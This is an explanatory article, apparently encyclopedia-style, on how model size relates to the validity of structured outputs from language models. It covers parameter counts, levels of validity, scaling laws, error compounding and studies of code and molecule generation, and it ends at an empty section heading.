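# Model size and the validity of structured outputs from language models

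## What parameter count measures and what makes an output valid

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Much of what these models write goes to other software rather than to a reader. A company may use a model to turn invoices into database records, and a chemist may use one to propose molecules in a notation that a simulation package accepts. In structured tasks like these, the output must follow rules that a program or a specialist can check, such as a grammar, a list of required fields or a fixed set of answers. Models differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, and larger ones cost more to run, so developers have a practical reason to ask whether a larger model will break the rules less often.

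### How a model produces text

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train the model by next-token prediction: they run real text through it and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They count this text in training tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion training tokens for one model, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025).

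A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model multiplies and adds with them to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The parameter count, written N, is how many of these numbers there are. Most of them are in matrices, and a matrix has as many parameters as its rows times its columns. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) adds 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary of an existing model. Each new token needs a row of 2,688 numbers in two separate matrices, one where text enters the model and one where it leaves. This adds 2 × 32,000 × 2,688, or about 172 million, parameters but no extra layers. N is a rough measure of a model's capacity. It does not reflect where the parameters are, or how much text the model learned from and how good that text was.

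A model trained only on next-token prediction tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out, for example by adding similar requests. Instruction tuning, a later round of training on requests paired with good responses, makes the model more likely to do what the user asks.

The user's software must then turn probabilities into actual tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting named temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model computes a score $z_i$ for token i, then

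$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high T brings the probabilities closer together, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every layer's weights take part in processing every token. Many recent models have a different design, the mixture of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how it works. An ordinary layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of large matrices that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has n such networks side by side, the experts, together with a small router that scores them for each token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their results:

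$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, $E_i$ is an expert, and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. The size of such a model can be given as total parameters, which are all the weights it contains, or as active parameters, which are the weights it uses for any one token.

Mixtral 8x7B, an early and much-studied model of this kind, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports that it has 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active. If s is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is the size of one expert summed over all layers, both in billions, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, so e is about 5.7 billion and s is about 1.7 billion. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the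 computation per token scales with the active count, but the machine must hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

The gap between total and active parameters can be far wider than in Mixtral. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, less than 4 percent of the total, with 16 of 896 experts running for each token. Before the weights were released, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives the same figure, but that calculation treats every parameter as part of an expert and ignores the weights that all tokens share. Even an exact active count depends on whether it includes the input embedding, the matrix that turns incoming tokens into numbers. The Indic model mentioned above has 31.75 billion total parameters, of which 3.31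 billion are active without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it.

The choice between total and active parameters matters most when comparing sizes within a model family. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one maker releases under one name, though their training recipes may not match. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. The largest model is about 48 times the size of the 14-billion model by total parameters, but only about 3 times by active parameters. A chart of validity against size would look quite different depending on which count it used.

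Many commercial models have no public parameter count. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the trained weights. Customers of a closed model only exchange text with the maker's servers, so the maker is the only authoritative source for its size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size. The category also covers architecture and other details, so a zero does not prove that the size in particular was missing. Disclosure can also vary within one company. Mistral published the sizes of one model family, but the index assessed it on a model outside that family, Mistral Medium 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the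 transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists the parameter count of a newer model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, as undisclosed. Companies probably withhold counts for commercial reasons, since a count would help rivals estimate what a model costs to train and serve.

### Levels of success

"Valid" is just as ambiguous as "large". Suppose a program uses a model to extract a person's name, age and current city from this sentence: "Amina Diallo, 34, left Leeds last year and now lives in Bristol." The output should be in JSON, a common text notation that puts named fields between braces. The program also supplies a schema, a formal description of the record, which requires name and city as strings of text and age as a whole number. The table shows five possible outputs.

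| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Possible person | Right for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Amina Diallo", "age": 34, "city": "Bristol"` | no | no | not checked | not checked |
| `{"name": "Amina Diallo", "city": "Bristol"}` | yes | no | not checked | not checked |
| `{"name": "Amina Diallo", "age": 340, "city": "Bristol"}` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `{"name": "Amina Diallo", "age": 34, "city": "Leeds"}` | yes | yes | yes | no |
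| `{"name": "Amina Diallo", "age": 34, "city": "Bristol"}` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

**Syntactic validity** means that the output parses in the required notation. The record without a closing brace is syntactically invalid, although all three of its values are right, because a standard JSON parser rejects the whole text. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests syntactic validity directly with a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) covering 18 formats. An output scores 1 if a parser accepts it or, for formats such as web pages, if the code renders, and 0 otherwise.

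**Schema validity** means that the output parses and has the required fields, nesting and types. The record without an age fails this check, as does one that gives the age as the string `"34"` instead of the number `34`.

**Domain validity** means that the output obeys the rules of its subject. A record that lists a person's age as 340 breaks those rules, but it can pass both the parser and the schema check. A schema designer can include some domain rules, such as a maximum age of 130, and this record would then fail the schema check. Many other rules are harder to put in a schema. Checking that each atom in a proposed molecule has a permitted number of bonds takes chemistry software, and checking that a player can finish a generated game level takes a program that tries to solve it.

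**Correctness** means that the values are the right ones for the input. Leeds is a real city and a person of 34 could well live there, so inspecting the record alone won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare it with the sentence or with a reference answer. Correctness therefore takes the most work to measure of all the levels, and errors at this level are the easiest to miss in use because downstream software accepts the record.

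Researchers who measure correctness have to decide what counts as a match and how to score outputs that failed earlier checks. The main measure in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the share of reference values that the model reproduces exactly. The record with Leeds and the record with the age of 340 each get two out of three. The two records that fail the parser or the schema get zero, because the benchmark gives no credit for values in any output that fails those checks. A model that answers "United States" where the reference has "American" also gets no credit for that field, so the benchmark reports a softer score as well, which gives partial credit for shared words. Under either rule, schema compliance and correctness differ in practice. Most models met the schema almost every time, but even the best of the 21 tested got only 83.0 percent of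 values exactly right on text. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark of data extraction from everyday emails, likewise reports the validity of the document separately from the accuracy of the extracted data.

The distinction also matters for constrained decoding, which blocks, at each generation step, any token that would break a grammar or schema. It can prevent the missing brace and the missing age, but not an error like mixing up Leeds and Bristol when the schema allows both.

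### Realism as a property of a set

Some structured tasks have no right answer. For example, a developer who needs test data for a booking system may ask a model to invent a thousand residents of a country, each with a name, an age and a city. Suppose that all thousand records parse, fit the schema and describe possible people, and that everyone in them is 30 years old. No single record is wrong, but the set is unrealistic. If one resident in seventy is 30, a realistic thousand would contain about 14 people of that age.

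**Realism** means that a set of outputs has a similar distribution to real examples. Judging it requires many samples and a comparison of more than averages. If a country's average age is 30, a set of generated people who are all 30 would match the average but not the spread of ages. Checking each field separately is not enough either, because ages and cities could each have the right spread even if the model had placed every pensioner in the same town.

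The decoding method affects realism. With a fixed prompt, greedy decoding returns the same invented resident every time, so a set of a thousand records can be valid but useless. Sampling at a higher temperature adds variety but also makes improbable tokens more likely, including those that break the notation. Jiang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both use greedy decoding, which suits tasks with a definite specification or answer, but their scores are not evidence about realism.

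### Why a claim about size needs a level

Suppose a small and a large model each process a thousand sentences like the one about Amina Diallo. Each produces 995 records that parse and fit the schema, but the small model gets every value right in 700 of them and the large model in 850. Whether size appears to matter therefore depends on whether we count schema-valid records or correct ones. The number of schema-valid records has reached saturation, the point past which more parameters barely change it, while the number of correct records can still rise.

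A single combined score can hide whether a model's errors are in syntax or content. For text formats such as JSON, Jiang and colleagues give a weight of 0.2 to syntax and 0.8 to the share of required elements found in the output. A model whose output always parses but contains only half of the required elements scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If unparseable outputs score zero, a model whose output fails to parse 40% of the time and is otherwise perfect also scores 0.6.

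Naming the level does not show whether size caused a difference. Two models with different N usually also differ in their training tokens, instruction tuning and language mix (the shares of human languages, programming languages and other notations in the training corpus). A controlled scaling experiment addresses this by training models of different sizes while data and method stay fixed or change by a stated rule. Such experiments are expensive at the largest sizes, so much of the evidence comes from finished models whose makers changed several things at once.

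## Why more parameters should raise validity, and why the gain should shrink

The theoretical case for larger models begins with a controlled scaling experiment that measured loss rather than validity. Loss is a score for next-token prediction. At one position it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

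### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with a formula that has three terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because several words can reasonably follow most pieces of text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps.

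The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding one of the published exponents made the predictions worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478 for the parameter term, and B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658 for the data term.

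The table applies the corrected formula to models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.075 | 2.250 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.075 | 2.053 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.075 | 1.964 |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the parameter term by about 2.2. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.197 and the second by 0.088. Above roughly 88 billion parameters, the data term is larger than the parameter term, and increasing model size cannot reduce the data term.

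With less training text, data becomes the limit at a much smaller model size. With 300 billion training tokens, the data term is 0.132, and the two terms are equal at about 17 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on that amount of text. Chinchilla was less than half as large but outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

Many recent small models have the opposite imbalance. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The rule of thumb for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. For this model the formula gives a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032, so a larger model trained on the same text should do noticeably better.

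That calculation goes far beyond the range of the original experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice on how to divide a training budget, but the exact formula is less certain. On one large set of training runs, an alternative formula from *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the original's error when extrapolating to larger models. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law in which only the larger of the two terms matters. Under that law, a model short of data would gain almost nothing from more parameters.

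### From token errors to whole outputs

Loss does not translate directly into validity. A loss of 1.964 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the next token, but some of the remaining 86 percent goes to other tokens that would also keep the output valid. For example, a record for an invented person will parse with any of thousands of names.

The relevant quantity is e, the probability that a given token breaks the output. If e is the same at every position and errors are independent, an output of n tokens is valid with probability

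$$P(\text{valid}) = (1-e)^n$$

For an output of 200 tokens, this gives a validity of about 13 percent when e is 1 percent, 82 percent when e is 0.1 percent and 98 percent when e is 0.01 percent. The first tenfold reduction in e adds 69 percentage points and the second adds 16. All further reductions together can add only 2, because validity can't exceed 100 percent. The second gain looks larger when measured in failures, which fall from 18 percent of outputs to 2 percent. That is a big difference for a company that processes a million records a day.

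Nobody has established how e depends on N in general. As an illustration, suppose that e is 1 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and shrinks in proportion to the parameter term in the scaling law. The share of valid outputs would then be:

| Output length | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 82% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 200 tokens | 13% | 41% | 67% | 83% |
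| 1,000 tokens | under 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 40% |

The same smooth improvement in e affects validity differently depending on output length. Short outputs are already nearly always valid. Long outputs almost always fail until the model is very large, so a chart of their validity would make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Results from data extraction fit the prediction that long outputs fail first. In *ExtractBench* (2026), 51 percent of all outputs were valid, but no output was valid for a schema with 369 fields, which covers companies' financial filings. Length is probably not the only reason, since a schema of that size is also harder to follow.

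### Errors that are neither constant nor independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. With a constant success rate p per step, the number of steps that a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of making no mistake is

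$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds falls to 50% after about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. Raising p by less than one percentage point therefore allows a task ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

In the experiment, all models except the two with 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families lasted for more turns than smaller ones, but errors became more frequent as the task went on, and even the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when the history contained more of them. Increasing model size did not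 eliminate this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not show it. The errors were mostly in arithmetic rather than format, so the experiment is evidence about correctness. A similar effect in syntax seems plausible, since a model that has made one formatting mistake then has a faulty example in its context.

Errors can also accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest, which the nearby text almost determines:

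$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose an output of 200 tokens has 10 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and every other token has a 0.001 percent chance. The whole output is then correct about 90 percent of the time. At 2,000 tokens, it is correct 89 percent of the time if there are still only 10 key tokens, but 36 percent if there are 100. The argument that accuracy decays slowly with length therefore depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the total number of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and note that nobody has measured all three quantities on one benchmark.

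They count syntax among the easy tokens. That is reasonable for a comma or quotation mark, but the right closing bracket for a deeply nested record can depend on text hundreds of tokens earlier. A longer JSON file tends to have more brackets, so k may well grow in proportion to n.

### The bracket-matching experiment

Brackets are a useful test because the rule for balancing them is simple and many notations use it. Wang (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content*, compared three sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, with the larger and newer Gemma. Wang gave each model a description of the rule and then a balanced string of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones. Another closing bracket would make the string invalid, so Wang used the probability that the model would add one as the error rate. The table shows the string lengths,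 in characters, at which this rate passed 50 and 95 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Length at 50% | Length at 95% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 14 | 20 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 24 | 32 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 32 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Gemma | 7.75 billion | 194 | 282 | 1.5 |

Wang's procedure measures the chance of an error at a single position after a string that Wang supplied. Wang describes these results as failures to generate strings of a given length, which makes the rate sound cumulative, as if 95 percent of 20-character strings from the smallest model contained a mistake. The numbers also rule out a cumulative rate with constant e. Under the compounding formula, the length at 95 percent error would be ln 0.05 / ln 0.5, or about 4.3, times the length at 50 percent. For the smallest model, that would be about 60 characters instead of the observed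 20.

The experiment therefore can't confirm or refute the formula as a whole, but it contradicts the assumption that e is constant. The chance of an error at the next position rises steeply as the string gets longer. After a long run of closing brackets, a model that is no longer tracking the count is likely to add another.

Within the GPT-2 family, the length at which the error rate passed 50 percent rose from 14 to 32 characters while the parameter count rose almost thirteenfold. The much larger step to Gemma is harder to interpret, because the two families are five years apart and differ in much more than size. The test also compares only two possible next tokens, an opening and a closing bracket, so a model that would have ended the string there, which is also valid, gets no credit.

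Other work suggests that small models fail at brackets for reasons other than a lack of capacity. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained tiny models only on brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. These models had two layers with one attention head each, while the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads in total. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The tiny models still got 98.2 to 100 percent of long-distance matches right.

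*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of seven general models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters as they completed short lines of code. All seven were perfect when the line needed one or two closing brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0 percent when it needed four. In these models a run of up to four closing brackets is a single token, so a model has to pick the right token rather than add brackets one at a time. The researchers found some components that reliably favoured the right token and many more that favoured wrong ones. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a single attention head did better than the whole model. Strengthening the reliable components took some models from 0 to about 100 percent without adding parameters. More parameters may still help a model trained on all kinds of text, but bracket matching itself needs very few.

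### The dispute over apparent thresholds

Researchers have long disagreed about sudden improvements like the one in the illustration for 1,000-token outputs. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On this view, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models.

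Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring rule. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a smooth decline in token errors produces a sharp rise in the score, as in the compounding formula. They tested this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with size for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers acknowledge that token errors are not independent, and they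 do not rule out that some emergent abilities are genuine.

Two later experiments found jumps in performance that remain under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text and tested them at many points during training. On two sets of multiple-choice exams, all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability they gave the correct choice, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. Models of different sizes with the same loss also performed about equally well, which suggests that size helped mainly by lowering the loss.

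Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance affects whether a small model learns to answer in the required format. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in some of the final layers with random numbers, and retrained the models on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times at each size. Some of the 0.5 billion runs ended near 0 percent accuracy because the model did not answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5 billion runs consistently scored around 25 percent or higher. The split among the smaller models also appeared in their loss, so the scoring rule did not cause it. If a developer trains only one model at each size, an unlucky run at one size followed by a lucky run at the next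 can look like a threshold in N.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. An all-or-nothing score is often the right measure for someone who depends on valid output, since a parser rejects a file with one missing bracket. A smooth measure is more useful for forecasting because it can show progress in small models while their validity is still near zero.

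### Why average loss need not predict validity

Even a precise forecast of loss may be a poor guide to validity, because loss averages over all tokens and only a few of them decide whether an output parses. Suppose a model gives the final closing brace of a 1,000-token record a probability of 1 percent. This adds 4.6/1,000, or 0.0046, to the record's average loss. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters lowered the predicted loss by 0.088, about nineteen times as much, and that whole gain could come from better word choice inside the text fields.

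*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a common class of language models with greedy decoding. Its example is a model that copies strings of 0s and 1s. If the model can copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence with near-certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them is close to zero. When the researchers tested a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end, the losses on the two became more similar as the strings grew, but the model became less likely to copy the final 1.

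Loss also doesn't depend on how a model distributes probability among the wrong tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) gives an example of two models that have the same loss because each assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right token at every step. The first model spreads the remaining 0.6 thinly over many tokens, so greedy decoding always picks the right one. The second gives 0.5 to a single wrong token, which greedy decoding always picks instead.

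This is consistent with the close link between loss and performance that Du and colleagues found. Their models had the same training text, tokens and architecture, so a lower loss probably reflected improvement on many kinds of text at once. When models are trained differently, one could have a lower loss because it predicts news articles better, and another because it predicts code better. Du and colleagues also tested knowledge and reasoning rather than whether an output parses.

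### Why syntax should come before content

Training rewards a model most for learning patterns that are common and easy to predict. JSON has few rules, and every JSON file in the training text repeats them, whereas a particular fact may appear only a handful of times. In extraction tasks the facts are in the prompt, but the model still has to work out, for example, which of two cities is the current one, and the answer is different for every sentence.

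Majumdar's theory supports the same conclusion. It treats code and other structured outputs as text in which most tokens depend on nearby tokens. It gives an upper limit on how far errors accumulate in such text, but a lower limit for free-form writing, where distant parts depend on each other. Nested brackets are an exception, as the GPT-2 results show.

The theory also separates errors that a better model could avoid from those that no model could. When the input fully determines what counts as acceptable, a model could in principle be perfectly reliable. But if a sentence mentions two cities without making clear which is current, more parameters can't supply the missing information. The model can still produce a valid record, so correctness can level off well below 100 percent while validity continues to rise.

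The experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed the expected order, since models had to learn the answer format before any knowledge could raise their scores. *VAREX* (2026) reports that format failures dominate the errors of models below 4 billion parameters in document extraction. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on text, and 19 of them produced unparseable JSON less than 2 percent of the time, although wrong values were common. One exception was GPT-OSS 20B, which has about 20 billion parameters and failed to produce valid JSON for 13.2 percent of records. It is far larger than any model in the bracket experiments, so a high parameter count does not guarantee even parseable JSON, the easiest level of success.

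## Training runs that vary size and hold the rest fixed

Finished models differ in more than size, so a small one can do as well as a much larger one. In *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27 models that write code and compared their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. PyCodeGPT, which has 110 million parameters, solved 8.3 percent of the problems at the first attempt, while a version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters solved 7.7 percent. BLOOM's training text covered many human languages as well as code, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of size.

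A controlled scaling experiment gives the most direct evidence on size because it varies size and holds the rest fixed. If its larger models produce more valid output, a different language mix or a better training recipe can't be the reason.

The researchers still have to decide how much text to train each model on. If every model gets the same amount, any difference between them comes from the number of parameters, N, but the largest models may have too little data. If the amount of text grows in proportion to N, each model gets a reasonable amount for its size, but any difference in validity then reflects both parameters and data.

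Because training is expensive, the models in these experiments are usually far smaller than commercial ones. Most experiments cover a single domain and stop after next-token prediction, without instruction tuning, so they can show whether a model has learned a notation but not whether it follows a schema that a user supplies. Many also train only one model at each size, and the 80 repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues showed that chance can substantially affect results.

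### Python programs

Early evidence came from code generation. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested dense models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters. The training corpus contained 2.81 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. The researchers did not add source code files, but 18.7 billion tokens, about 0.7 percent of the corpus, came from web pages that mixed code with prose, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites.

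The test had 500 short Python problems, each with a one-sentence description and three checks that a correct program had to pass. The researchers showed the model a few solved examples, then sampled 80 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.5.

Even the smallest models wrote syntactically correct Python about 80 percent of the time, but many of those programs still crashed. Most of the smallest model's programs had either a syntax error or a type error, such as adding a number to a piece of text. If about 20 percent had syntax errors, type errors must have stopped at least another 30 percent. Python normally detects a type error only when the program runs, so a syntactically valid program can still produce nothing.

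Both kinds of error became much rarer as size increased. Over 63 percent of the 137-billion-parameter model's failures were programs that ran but failed a check. About 17 percent of its programs were correct, so roughly half of all the programs it wrote ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

The share of problems that at least one of the 80 programs solved rose linearly with the logarithm of model size across the whole range, reaching about 60 percent for the largest model. This measure is generous because many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs out of 80. The share of all programs that were correct also rose with size, but less predictably.

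The three checks also let some wrong solutions pass. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder checks for 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29. They estimate that about 12 percent of the apparent solutions would fail such checks.

Some of the difficulty came from the questions themselves. On a set of 100 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 35 percent of the original versions and 45 percent after the researchers clarified descriptions and corrected checks. The 68-billion-parameter model solved 48 percent of the originals. These fixes helped the smaller model almost as much as an 8.5-fold increase in size, although the three-problem gap could easily be chance.

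Zan and colleagues measured syntax errors separately, using ten programs per HumanEval problem from models in several families. Larger models generally made fewer. The largest CodeGen-Mono model, with 16.1 billion parameters, had syntax errors in only 6 percent of its programs. "Mono" marks the versions whose training finished with a single programming language, Python. The share of HumanEval problems that the family solved at the first attempt was:

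| CodeGen-Mono size | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 12.8% |
| 2.7 billion | 23.7% |
| 6.1 billion | 26.1% |
| 16.1 billion | 29.3% |

Eliminating every syntax error would have raised the largest model's score by at most six percentage points. Nearly two thirds of its programs parsed but did the wrong thing. Current models write far better code than any of these, so the order in which the errors disappeared is now more informative than the absolute rates. That order matches the theoretical expectation that models learn syntax before content.

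### Valid molecules at six sizes

A more recent study, *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026), covers much smaller models in much greater detail. It includes over 30,000 experiments with NovoMolGen, a family of 42 models, all trained from scratch on molecules written as text.

The main notation was SMILES, which writes atoms as letters and puts branches in parentheses. Ethanol is `CCO`, and acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, where the equals sign marks a double bond. The string `CC(=O` is syntactically invalid because its parenthesis never closes. `CC(C)(C)(C)C` follows the grammar, but it gives the second carbon five bonds, and carbon normally forms only four. The researchers checked generated strings with RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects both kinds of mistake. Their validity rate therefore combines syntactic validity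 with part of domain validity.

The researchers trained reference models in six sizes, from 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 100 million molecules filtered from PubChem, a public database. They also changed the notation, tokens, architecture and corpus one at a time, comparing models of the same size with the same number of training tokens.

To decide how much text to train each model on, the researchers first compared models of different sizes at fixed computation budgets. At each budget, a model that was too small lacked capacity, and one that was too large was trained on too little text. The best size rose from about 2.5 million parameters at the smallest budget to about 700 million at the largest. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gave a loss within 1 percent of the lowest achievable at every budget, so the researchers used that ratio when comparing sizes. The largest model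 therefore processed 2,000 times as much text as the smallest, and the differences between sizes in this study reflect the combined effect of size and data.

Loss is measured in bits per molecule, so the logarithms are base 2 and each molecule's loss is the sum over its tokens rather than the average. An average PubChem molecule has 47 tokens. The largest model's loss of 45.0 bits means that it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 51 percent, compared with 35 percent for the smallest model.

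To measure generation, the researchers sampled 30,000 molecules from each model at a temperature of 1. The table shows the results for the PubChem models.

| Parameters | Loss, bits per molecule | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 71.5 | 31.0% |
| 5 million | 54.1 | 90.1% |
| 32 million | 48.1 | 96.1% |
| 157 million | 46.0 | 96.8% |
| 300 million | 45.5 | 97.2% |
| 1 billion | 45.0 | 97.8% |

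Most of the gain in validity came between 0.5 million and 5 million parameters, a range that is tiny for a general language model. Validity was already close to saturation at 32 million parameters, and going to 1 billion added only 1.7 percentage points. That reduced the share of invalid molecules from 3.9 to 2.2 percent, which could matter to someone who generates millions of them.

The compounding formula from the theoretical argument gives a rough error rate per token. For a 47-token molecule, a validity of 31.0 percent corresponds to an error rate of 2.5 percent. The rate falls to 0.22 percent at 5 million parameters, 0.085 percent at 32 million and 0.047 percent at 1 billion. The first tenfold increase in size reduced the error rate by 91 percent, while the 31-fold increase from 32 million to 1 billion reduced it by about 45 percent. Loss is a poor guide to these changes, since it fell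 by only about a quarter over the first step.

Training data and notation also affected validity. A 32-million-parameter model trained on ChEMBL, a smaller collection of biologically active molecules, reached 97.8 percent, the same as the billion-parameter PubChem model. A model of the same size that used SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string corresponds to a molecule, reached 99.4 percent.

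### Recognising validity and producing it

Balaji and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activations could be used to tell valid molecules from corrupted strings. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activations and left the model unchanged. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.86 for the smallest model to 0.99 for the largest.

At 0.5 million parameters, the probe was right 86 percent of the time, but only 31 percent of the molecules the model generated were valid. A probe can detect a corrupted string from a single obvious flaw, whereas a model must avoid a mistake at every token to generate a valid molecule. The probe results show that the activations contain information about validity, but not that the model uses it when generating molecules.

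The probes are more useful as evidence of what a model learns first. In the 32-million-parameter model, the validity probe made 90 percent of its eventual improvement within the first 0.1 training tokens per parameter (about 3.2 million tokens, or 68,000 molecules). Probes for physical and chemical properties, such as molecular weight, needed 1.5 tokens per parameter to reach the same share of theirs.

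These other probes also improved more with model size. For physical and chemical properties, R², the share of the variation in a property that a probe can predict, rose from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.94 in the largest. For docking scores, which estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, it rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Models thus continued to learn more about chemistry well past the size at which they had learned most of what they needed to write valid strings.

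### The distance from real molecules

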